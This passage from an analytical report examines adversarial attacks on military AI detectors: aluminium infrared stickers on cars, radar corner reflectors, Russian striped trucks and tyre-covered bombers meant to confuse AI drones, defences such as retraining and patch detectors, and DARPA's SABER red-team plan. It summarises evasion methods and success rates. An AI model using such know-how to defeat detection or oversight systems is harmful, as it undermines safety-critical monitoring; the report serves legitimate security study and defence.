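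Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) say in *Infrared Adversarial Car Stickers* that both experiments used model cars. Wei and colleagues give no scale when they describe the tests. If the models were 1:24, a common size, a distance of 5 metres would correspond to 120 metres from a real car. Heat is harder to scale, because a model has no engine and is made of different materials.

### Aluminium stickers on two real cars

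Zhu and colleagues describe their experiment as the first infrared attack on real cars. They photographed a Mercedes A200L with a thermal camera, built a 3D model of its heat pattern, and optimised the outlines of five stickers for the doors, roof, bonnet and rear. They cut the stickers from aluminium film 0.08 mm thick. Aluminium has an emissivity of about 0.1, compared with about 0.8 for a car's surface.

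A surface that emits little reflects more of the radiation around it. Suppose the bonnet is at 40 °C and its surroundings are at 25 °C. The paint emits and reflects a total of about 525 watts per square metre and the aluminium sticker about 457, so the sticker looks cooler. If the bonnet cools to 25 °C, both values fall to 447 and the sticker no longer stands out, except where it reflects something colder, such as a clear sky. The attack should therefore weaken after the engine has been off for a while.

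The group tested two full-size cars in ground-level and underground car parks, using 3,688 thermal images. It also tested 1:24 scale models heated with hot water. The table gives the share of cars that the detector missed.

| Car | No stickers | Random shapes | Optimised shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:24 models | 19.1% | 35.4% | 84.9% |
| Real cars, engine running | 0.7% | 6.2% | 91.5% |
| Real cars, engine off for an hour | 1.9% | 5.7% | 88.4% |

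Turning the engine off made only a small difference. Unlike the trials with printed roof sheets, this trial included an unoptimised control on a full-size car, which showed that nearly all of the effect came from the optimised shapes. Model cars were a poor substitute for full-size ones because the detector missed a fifth of the models even without stickers. Part of a high success rate on a model car may therefore reflect how hard the model is to recognise.

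The result still applies only to cameras close to the ground. The tripod was 1 to 2 metres high, and in simulation the group tested distances of 1 to 8 metres. The group also knew which detector it was attacking, but in simulation the same stickers hid the car from six other detectors in 73% to 96% of views, compared with 17% to 50% for random shapes.

As in the test with the full-size Audi, some of the cars counted as missed may have been detected, but with a badly fitting box. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to counting such cases as successful attacks, because a self-driving car would still brake if the software drew a box round only the upper half of a pedestrian.

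Bare aluminium doesn't hide a vehicle from an ordinary camera, and a fixed pattern can't adjust when the ground warms up or the weather changes. *AdvDyn* proposes a patch that can change its emissivity to suit its surroundings.

### Radar and corner reflectors

Zhang and colleagues studied synthetic aperture radar, which sends out pulses as it moves along a path and combines the echoes into a detailed image. It works at night, and a printed pattern has no useful effect on it. To change the image, an attacker has to change how much energy returns to the radar.

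A corner reflector does this with three metal plates that meet at right angles, like the inside corner of a box. A pulse bounces off the plates and returns in the direction it came from. With square plates of side a and a radar wavelength λ, the reflector looks to the radar like an object with an area, called its radar cross-section, of up to

$$\sigma_{radar} = \frac{12\pi a^4}{\lambda^2}$$

At a wavelength of 2.5 cm, a reflector with plates 30 cm wide has a radar cross-section of about 500 square metres, the same figure as in the RAND report. Doubling the width multiplies the cross-section by 16. The reflector appears as a bright spot that can obscure whatever is next to it.

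Zhang and colleagues tested in simulation how a reflector one foot (30 cm) wide affects the automated recognition of vehicles by radar. They trained a detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle, using real radar images of the vehicles pasted into larger scenes, then added the reflector's calculated reflection.

| Test | mAP |
|---|---|
| No reflectors | 57 |
| Reflectors at random places in the scene | 57 |
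| Reflector at the centre of each vehicle | 32 |
| Same reflectors, after retraining the detector | 56 |

Random placement is a useful control because it shows that bright spots elsewhere don't disturb the detector. Retraining restored almost all of the lost performance, but the group retrained and tested the detector on the same arrangement, with reflectors at the centre of the vehicles. An enemy could move the reflectors or use larger ones. Zhang and colleagues expected a large enough reflector to hide a vehicle completely, and retraining can't recover information missing from the image.

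They nevertheless consider reflectors a poor choice for hiding something. Simple software without any AI can find the bright spots, which might prompt the other side to send a camera. Transmitters that feed false signals to the radar could hide a vehicle from people as well as software, but they require very accurate tracking of the radar. A side that can hide vehicles this way has little reason to use a pattern that fools only the AI.

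### Defences and their costs

The radar test shows how well retraining can work once the defender knows the pattern. But someone has to notice the attack first, and the software gives no error message when it misses a vehicle. Zhang and colleagues describe the time needed to notice as highly variable, depending partly on luck and on how often people check the software's work. After the defender retrains the model, the attacker can compute a new pattern, but has to repaint the vehicles and may need new information about the model.

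A defender can instead train a second detector to find the patches. Van Etten trained one on ten older patches, and it found those ten almost perfectly. In his later test with 24 new patches, the patch detector scored 0.75 on average for the ten it had been trained on and 0.64 for the other 14. Much of the difference came from two black-and-white patches that it almost missed. One of these also hid vehicles better than any other patch in the test, lowering the vehicle detector's score to 0.25. Van Etten had not designed this patch to evade the patch detector, and an attacker who knew about that detector could optimise a pattern against both. The second detector also needs extra computing power and adds its own false alarms.

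Adversarial training is meant to prepare the model for patterns that nobody has used yet. In Wei and colleagues' digital tests on pedestrians, it lowered the success rate of the infrared patch from 93.6% to 64.6% and that of the combined patch from 73.3% to 50%. Smoothing the image lowered the rates much less, since an insulating patch has no fine detail to remove. Zhu and colleagues tried adversarial training and four other defences against their car stickers in simulation, and none brought the success rate below 88.8%. Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation, because the program has to compute new attacks throughout. An attacker who obtains the hardened model can rerun the optimisation with the new weights.

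In one of RAND's tests, scrambling an image's pixels before passing the image to the model made attacks much less effective, because the attacker could not easily copy the scrambling. It also lowered the model's accuracy on unaltered images by 20%, which would be a serious drawback for a system that already misses many vehicles.

The RAND group's idea of running detectors at several image scales adds false alarms, and it helps only if patches work poorly when their size changes. Cao and colleagues confirmed this weakness in more recent work on pedestrians. Patches optimised on pictures about 600 pixels across did poorly on pictures of 1,200 pixels or more, where people take up a smaller part of the image. But attackers can adapt. When Cao and colleagues padded the training pictures so that people kept their original size in pixels, and changed the loss function, they reached success rates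 of up to 52% on unfamiliar detectors and 54% on unfamiliar image collections. Their measure is strict in counting an attack on a person as a failure if any box touches that person, but lenient in counting a whole picture as a success if just one person in a crowd is hidden.

### Combining sensors

How much a thermal camera or radar helps against a pattern depends on how the software combines the sensors. Suppose each of three sensors misses an ordinary vehicle 20% of the time, and a pattern raises the camera's rate to 90% without affecting the other two. If the sensors fail independently, the system misses the vehicle this often:

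| Rule for reporting a vehicle | Ordinary vehicle | Vehicle with the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor detects it | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| At least two sensors detect it | 10.4% | 32.8% |

The first rule makes the pattern almost useless, but it reports every false alarm from every sensor. The second rule filters out many false alarms, but under it the pattern triples the number of missed vehicles even though it fools only one sensor.

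Real sensors can also fail together. Zhang and colleagues cite an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. It had cameras, radar and lidar, and two of the three failed to detect her correctly as she pushed a bicycle across the road. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its label for her at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of her previous movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. A pattern might defeat software like this by making a truck's label keep changing, even if it neither hid the truck nor gave it any particular label.

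The RAND group recommends keeping one record for each object and adding every new detection to it, regardless of its label. Uber later changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. US accident investigators reported that the updated system would have prevented the collision.

Attackers have begun to adapt to combined sensors too. Wei and colleagues' white aerogel patch fooled separate detectors for the two kinds of camera. Newer systems often use a single detector that merges both images, which works only if the images line up. Zhu and colleagues exploit this by combining a patch that resembles rust or dried mud with a shift in the vehicle's position in the infrared image. The shift can be up to 12 pixels in each direction for the smallest objects.

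The shift happens in software, which cuts the vehicle out of the infrared image, fills the gap and pastes the vehicle back beside it. No patch could do this to a real vehicle. Zhu and colleagues justify the shift as a simulation of the mismatch between two cameras that record a moving scene at slightly different times. If the cameras are a thirtieth of a second apart, a car driving at 20 metres per second moves 67 cm between the two pictures, or about 7 pixels at 10 pixels per metre. The attack is therefore stronger evidence that merged detectors can be fragile than that paint could defeat one. An army could reduce the mismatch by synchronising its cameras.

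### When a person looks, and when nobody does

A pattern that fools software may make a vehicle easier for people to find. Someone watching live video of a road would probably notice a truck covered in bright blotches before a dusty green one. If the enemy uses both software and people, an army has to decide which is more likely to see the vehicle first.

Where people review only what the software reports, as in RAND's scenario, adding random checks gives them some chance of seeing a vehicle the software missed. If analysts check 1% of all ten-second clips, a vehicle that stays in view for ten minutes has a 45% chance of appearing in at least one of them. The analysts still have to notice the vehicle without a box on the screen to mark it, and it may have left by the time they do.

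Operators have even less time during an attack. If an operator needs two seconds to recognise a mistake and react, a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 40 metres in that time. If jamming has cut the video link, or the drone chooses its own targets, nobody reviews the decision. A bright pattern then has no disadvantage during the drone's approach, although it may still attract the attention of whoever decides where to send the next drone.

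Zhang and colleagues suggest that software could flag a vehicle for human review when its detectors disagree. This would expose some hidden vehicles, since a pattern that fools the camera creates a conflict with the other sensors. In the example with three sensors, analysts would have to review the patterned vehicle 90% of the time, but they would also have to review an ordinary vehicle 48% of the time. An enemy could add to their work with decoys, and the RAND group warns that enough false alarms could force the defender to ignore the AI system.

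## Painted trucks and covered aircraft in the war in Ukraine

In late May 2026, pictures of Russian army trucks painted all over in black and white stripes began to circulate on social media. Russian bloggers described the paint as an attempt to confuse drones that use AI. Almost three years earlier, Russia had laid tyres on the wings of its bombers, apparently also to deceive image recognition. Nobody has reported that Russia optimized the stripes or the arrangement of the tyres against a recognition model.

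### Unfamiliar instead of optimised

An adversarial pattern is optimised against a particular model or a substitute for it. Stripes and tyres only make an object out of distribution, meaning that it looks unlike the model's training images. A detector trained on thousands of pictures of green trucks may still recognise a striped one by its wheels and cab, or it may depend so much on colour that its score falls sharply. Even the developers would have to test the model to find out which happens.

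An army can use this kind of deception without a captured drone or access to the model's weights or gradients, but it can't control how the software responds. The software might miss the truck, label it as a bus or detect it as usual.

The toy linear classifier described earlier, which gave a truck a total of +20 and labelled anything above zero "truck", shows the difference between random and optimised paint. A coat of paint that changes every pixel by 100 levels, up or down at random, typically moves the total by about 10. Half of such coats raise the total, and only about one in 40 pushes it below zero. Optimised paint with the same contrast would lower it by 1,000.

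Stripes on a real truck may reduce detection more than this, since they also cover the colours and textures that a detector has learned to recognise. Researchers have come closest to testing this in the laboratory with the unoptimised patterns they use as controls. Some of these patterns lowered a detector's scores considerably, while others had almost no effect. Random colours rarely made a detector report a car as a bus, so an army can't expect unoptimised patterns to produce a specific wrong label.

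### Tyres on the wings of bombers

The tyres appeared on Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Russia's Engels-2 air base after Ukraine had attacked the base several times with long-range drones. The military news site The War Zone suggested in *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* that Russia might want to break up the aircraft's infrared signature, which could confuse cruise missiles that use image matching to compare their camera's view with stored pictures. The site added that nobody knew how well this worked. Ukraine had begun to receive Storm Shadow missiles, which have infrared cameras, and was starting to use a version of its own Neptune missile that reportedly had one too. Other observers thought the tyres might give some physical protection against drones.

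Unlike paint, tyres placed on an aircraft change its shape, and rubber warms and cools at a different rate from a thin metal skin. The tyres could therefore change how the aircraft looks in thermal images as well as ordinary ones.

In a public discussion about AI in September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, called the tyres a "classic unclassified example" and said that with tyres on the wings, "a lot of computer vision models" have difficulty recognising a plane. The War Zone, in *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires* (2024), presented her remark as confirmation of Russia's purpose. Her quoted words support a narrower claim about computer vision models in general, and include no failure rate or example of a missile missing a bomber. She may have known of tests that she could not discuss.

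Moore's main point was that models need to be updated quickly. She wanted soldiers who notice a change in the enemy's appearance to be able to label new pictures and have the model retrained on them. If this takes six months and the enemy replaces the tyres with something else the next day, she said, it achieves very little.

Russia also painted silhouettes of Tu-95s on the tarmac at Engels-2, and the outline of a submarine, with a fake tower, at a naval base. In RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields, new satellite images show* (2024), Justin Bronk, an airpower analyst at the British defence think tank, said the likely aim was to draw attack drones with simple cameras away from real aircraft. A silhouette has to resemble the images a model was trained on, whereas tyres make a real aircraft resemble them less. The two may work best together, because a model might give a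 clean painted outline a higher score than a tyre-covered bomber beside it.

A flat picture is also a poor imitation because it has no engines to warm up and never moves. General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said in August 2024 that an enemy with advanced algorithms would immediately discount a mere inflatable F-35. He said a decoy also has to imitate an aircraft's signature and daily routine.

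### The striped trucks

The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* identified two models of heavy truck, the Ural and the KamAZ, and two paint designs. One has broad, mostly straight stripes and the other has swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover most of the truck's exterior, including the wheels and tyres. Covering the tyres could matter, because Liang and colleagues blamed uncovered parts such as tyres for the weaker effect of their computed pattern at low camera angles. The public evidence is a few photographs, which do not show how many trucks Russia has painted.

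The explanation of the paint's purpose comes from Russian media and bloggers. *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), published by the Russian site www1.ru on 31 May, reported that the design on a KamAZ was a response to the optical systems of the Hornet, an American-made attack drone that Ukraine uses. A Russian blogger gave the same explanation in *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), an article by the French broadcaster France 24 that Modern Ghana republished. He added that the Hornet uses AI in the last phase of its flight.

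Most reports compare the trucks to the "dazzle" ships of the First World War. The British artist Norman Wilkinson devised dazzle camouflage in 1917 to make submarine crews misjudge a ship's speed and heading. Crews had to estimate these from visual cues such as the height of the masts and the angle of the bow, Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University told France 24. A torpedo of that time couldn't change course after launch, so a bad estimate could make it miss, whereas a drone can see its target and correct its course until impact. *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, by Khomenko, also cites the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, which noted that recognition software does not depend on the measurements dazzle was designed to spoil. The record of dazzle at sea is therefore little help in judging the trucks.

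### What the Hornet does and what its operator does

The Hornet is a fixed-wing drone with a wingspan of about 2.2 metres, made by the American company Perennial Autonomy. Much of the public information about it comes from Russian examinations of wreckage. *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) summarises these along with media reports. The drone usually flies along roads at a height of up to 200 metres. Its software labels recognised objects by type on the operator's screen, and the operator decides which one to attack. From an average of 300 to 500 metres away, the drone can lock on to the target and dive at it without further help, which makes most vehicle-mounted jammers useless. Some dives have missed, reportedly because the automatic guidance failed to allow for small obstacles.

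RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, calls this a "choose-and-forget" attack and says it could let one operator oversee several drones. In Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (2026), Ukraine's defence ministry also describes drones that identify targets in the final phase of flight.

The software can apparently also recognise a type of target and attack it without the operator, according to an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. He said that a person "usually" makes the decision, then described his unit's policy as leaving it "exclusively" to a person. A spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian government initiative for defence technology, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises strikes. George Barros of the Institute for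 the Study of War, an American think tank, told France 24 that the Hornet can select a target even after losing its link to the pilot. But he also called the precise role of AI unclear, and the manufacturer declined to comment, according to Modern Ghana's *Ukraine* (2026).

The paint is most likely to work during the search, when the software has to detect a truck among everything else on a road. After the operator has selected the truck, the drone may only need to follow that part of the image, whatever the object is, and sharp black and white edges could make that easier. The War Zone also assumes that the paint is meant for the search phase, whereas the Russian blogger pointed to the end of the flight. He may be right if the Hornet's software checks the target's type again during the dive, but the manufacturer has not published how the lock works.

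The stripes also have to be visible at the distance from which the drone searches for targets. If its camera has an 84-degree field of view and produces an image 1,920 pixels wide, a truck 8 metres long at 400 metres is 21 pixels long, and a stripe 30 cm wide is less than one pixel. The stripes then blur into grey, and the truck looks pale, which may not differ much from trucks in the detector's training data. With a 30-degree lens, the same stripe would be nearly 3 pixels wide. Neither the Hornet's lens nor the width of the stripes is public, so it is uncertain whether the software can detect the stripes before the drone is close.

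### Why experts and soldiers disagree

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint may be more effective than many people realise, because the trucks no longer resemble the training images. He expects any one design to work only briefly, because developers can retrain the model on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles. Russia can then change the paint, and the cycle starts again.

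Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that a military model might be especially easy to confuse because its developers have to keep its categories narrow. If they train it on military buses, they don't want it to generalize to school buses. A model that accepts only close matches is less likely to classify a civilian vehicle as a target, but also more likely to miss an army truck with odd paint.

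De Cubber said the patterns would affect the detector if they were missing from its training data. *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), a summary by Humphreys's own UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, turned this conditional claim into a statement that experts "confirm" the patterns can throw optical systems off. As far as RFE/RL reports, neither expert had tested the paint on a Ukrainian model.

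Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said in a television interview on 3 June that modern attack drones and targeting systems can hit a vehicle however Russia paints it. "We will hit these zebras, ostriches, rhinos, whatever they paint themselves as," he said, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures, and a commander has an interest in telling the enemy that its countermeasures are useless. The Azov officer also said that Russia had no effective countermeasure yet, but his examples were nets and men with shotguns, not paint.

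Kolesnyk and Humphreys could both be right, because Humphreys was talking about the software and Kolesnyk about the whole attack. As an invented example, suppose the software flags 70% of ordinary trucks and 20% of striped ones. An operator who watches one drone's video notices half of the ordinary trucks that the software missed and 80% of the striped ones, since they stand out. Together, the software and the operator find 85% of ordinary trucks and 84% of striped ones, so the stripes make almost no difference. An operator who watches several drones notices only 10% of the missed ordinary trucks and 20% of the missed striped ones, which lowers the totals to 73% and 36%.

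| Who watches the video | Ordinary trucks found | Striped trucks found |
|---|---|---|
| An operator with one drone | 85% | 84% |
| An operator with several drones | 73% | 36% |
| Nobody | 70% | 20% |

In the first row, the paint fools the software most of the time but doesn't help the truck. It starts to help as each operator takes on more drones, so Russia may have adopted it slightly too early. In July 2026, UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026) noted that remote operators still fly the drones, but predicted that AI would take over more of the work and that such tactics would become common.

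One of the Russian bloggers who reported the paint thought that breaking up a truck's silhouette was unlikely to affect the modern algorithms in attack drones, and added that the paint's effect could only be judged in combat. He had no obvious motive to play down his own side's idea, but he offered no more data than Kolesnyk did.

Branka Marijan, who studies military technology at the Canadian research group Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that the paint would offer little protection against a drone that relies mainly on thermal imaging. Defense Express raised the same objection. The objection is sound in general but may not apply to most Hornets. Shumlianskyi describes the drone as having two daytime cameras and says that Russian reports of a thermal camera, which began in early spring 2026, concerned experimental use. Nick Reynolds, a land warfare analyst at RUSI, said his judgement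 depended on how a drone combines its cameras and on whether Russia adds thermal camouflage or uses a paint that reduces the heat signature.

### Retraining and the risk to civilian trucks

Ukraine could also use the paint to find Russian vehicles. The War Zone suggests that drones could be trained to recognize the patterns, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them and any vehicle carrying them is certainly Russian. The patterns would give a drone's camera good evidence of which side a vehicle belongs to, which it usually lacks.

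Marijan warned France 24 that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may react to anything similar, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or a print on a building. The Hornets search for targets on roads that military and civilian traffic share, so even a low error rate could be serious. If 1,000 civilian trucks and 10 striped army trucks used a road in a day, a detector that flagged 90% of the striped trucks and wrongly flagged 1% of the civilian ones would produce 9 correct alarms and 10 false ones. A drone attacking by itself would have no operator to reject the false alarms.

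Developers might do better to train the model to ignore paint altogether. They could do this without waiting for thousands of photographs, because software can add random stripes, swirls and colours to existing pictures of trucks, and a model trained on these would have to rely more on shape. The War Zone notes that developers can train such algorithms quickly in a digital environment, but considers it unclear how hard it would be to handle an endless variety of patterns. If this training worked, Russia would have to change the shape of its trucks, for example with frames or loose covers, which takes more work than repainting them.

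The Brave1 spokesman told RFE/RL that Russia was continuously testing new camouflage and Ukraine was continuously adapting. He declined to give specifics and did not say whether the paint had ever caused a problem that Ukraine needed to fix.

### What would count as a measured effect

Neither side appears to have published a comparison of painted and unpainted trucks, a loss count that separates them, or an account of a model update in response to the paint. A video of a burning striped truck would show only that the paint doesn't always work, and a lack of such videos would be weak evidence that it helps. If 2% of the trucks on a road had stripes and the paint had no effect, 50 strike videos would show one striped truck on average, with a 36% chance of showing none.

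Loss counts would be better evidence, but only if compared with the traffic. If 5% of the trucks on a route are striped and only 2% of the destroyed ones are, the paint may have helped. The difference could also arise if Russia paints its most valuable trucks first and sends them at night or by safer roads.

The most useful evidence would compare the share of striped trucks that the software flags with the share of ordinary trucks it flags from the same height, in the same light and on the same roads. A study should count trucks, not frames, because 300 frames of one vehicle are not 300 independent tests. If the software flagged 70% of ordinary trucks, the study would need about 93 trucks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50% for striped ones. It should also include trucks painted a plain but unusual colour, to show whether the stripes matter or any fresh coat of paint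 would have the same effect.

A Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones put the Hornet's success rate above 80%, according to France 24. This figure is not a good baseline, because France 24 does not explain whether it is a share of launches, dives or something else. It also measures hits, while the paint is supposed to act earlier, on recognition.

Ukraine can make the comparison much more easily than Russia because its developers have the model and can run it on recorded video of striped trucks that operators found by eye, while Russia sees only which trucks come back. Russia could learn more from captured drones, and a Russian volunteer organisation has written a 100-page report on the Hornet's components. France 24's account of that report mentions processors for AI but not a recovered recognition model. If Russia recovered one, it could test paint patterns before using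 them and replace improvised stripes with a pattern computed to evade the model.

### DARPA's plan for tests in the field

DARPA stated in March 2025 that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings, although the tyres on aircraft had been in the news for well over a year. The statement is consistent with that coverage, because neither the tyres nor the paint on the trucks was an optimised attack, and nobody had published a measurement of the effect of either.

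DARPA's SABER programme is meant to produce such measurements for American systems. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), by the programme's manager, sets out a 24-month plan. After four months of preparation, a red team, which plays the enemy, spends nine months attacking a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain, then nine months attacking a drone that can scout or strike on its own. Each nine-month exercise contains four experiments. The red team may use printed patches, hacking and electronic warfare, among other methods. According to DARPA, each experiment lasts at least a week, and the red team's knowledge of its target ranges from complete access to a "hidden-box" level. The organisers also intend to examine how much it matters whether an attack is easy to notice, as the stripes on trucks are.

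The main measure is called red team effectiveness:

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of producing the attack, scaled to a common range, and the three weights θ add up to 1. Suppose a vehicle averages 5 metres per second normally and 3 under attack, so P is 0.6. With T at 0.5, C at 0.4 and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, R is 1.90. If a better attack slows the vehicle to 2 metres per second, P falls to 0.4 and R rises 24% to 2.35. The plan requires an increase of 20% over the first experiment by the third, and the goal is 40% by the fourth.

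R is flawed evidence of whether attacks work. In the same example, producing the original attack five times as fast would also raise R to 2.35, although the vehicle would drive no slower than before. P is more informative, and it measures the performance of a whole system instead of a detector's score. But it compares an attack with no attack. Unless the red team also tries unoptimised patterns, a good result for a printed patch would not show whether a few stripes of white paint would have worked as well.

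The ground vehicle exercise also poses a somewhat different problem from hiding a truck, because it aims to stop a robot from finding its way. The drone exercise is closer to that problem, and DARPA will also take into account the effect on the decisions of a person supervising the system, which the laboratory tests of patches and camouflage left out.

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a SABER contract worth $3.9 million for BAE Systems in February 2026. If the 24 months started around then, the ground vehicle exercise is under way and the drone exercise will begin in about March 2027. DARPA does not appear to have published any results. It may never publish most of them, because the programme is classified as secret and participants need DARPA's approval to publish anything.
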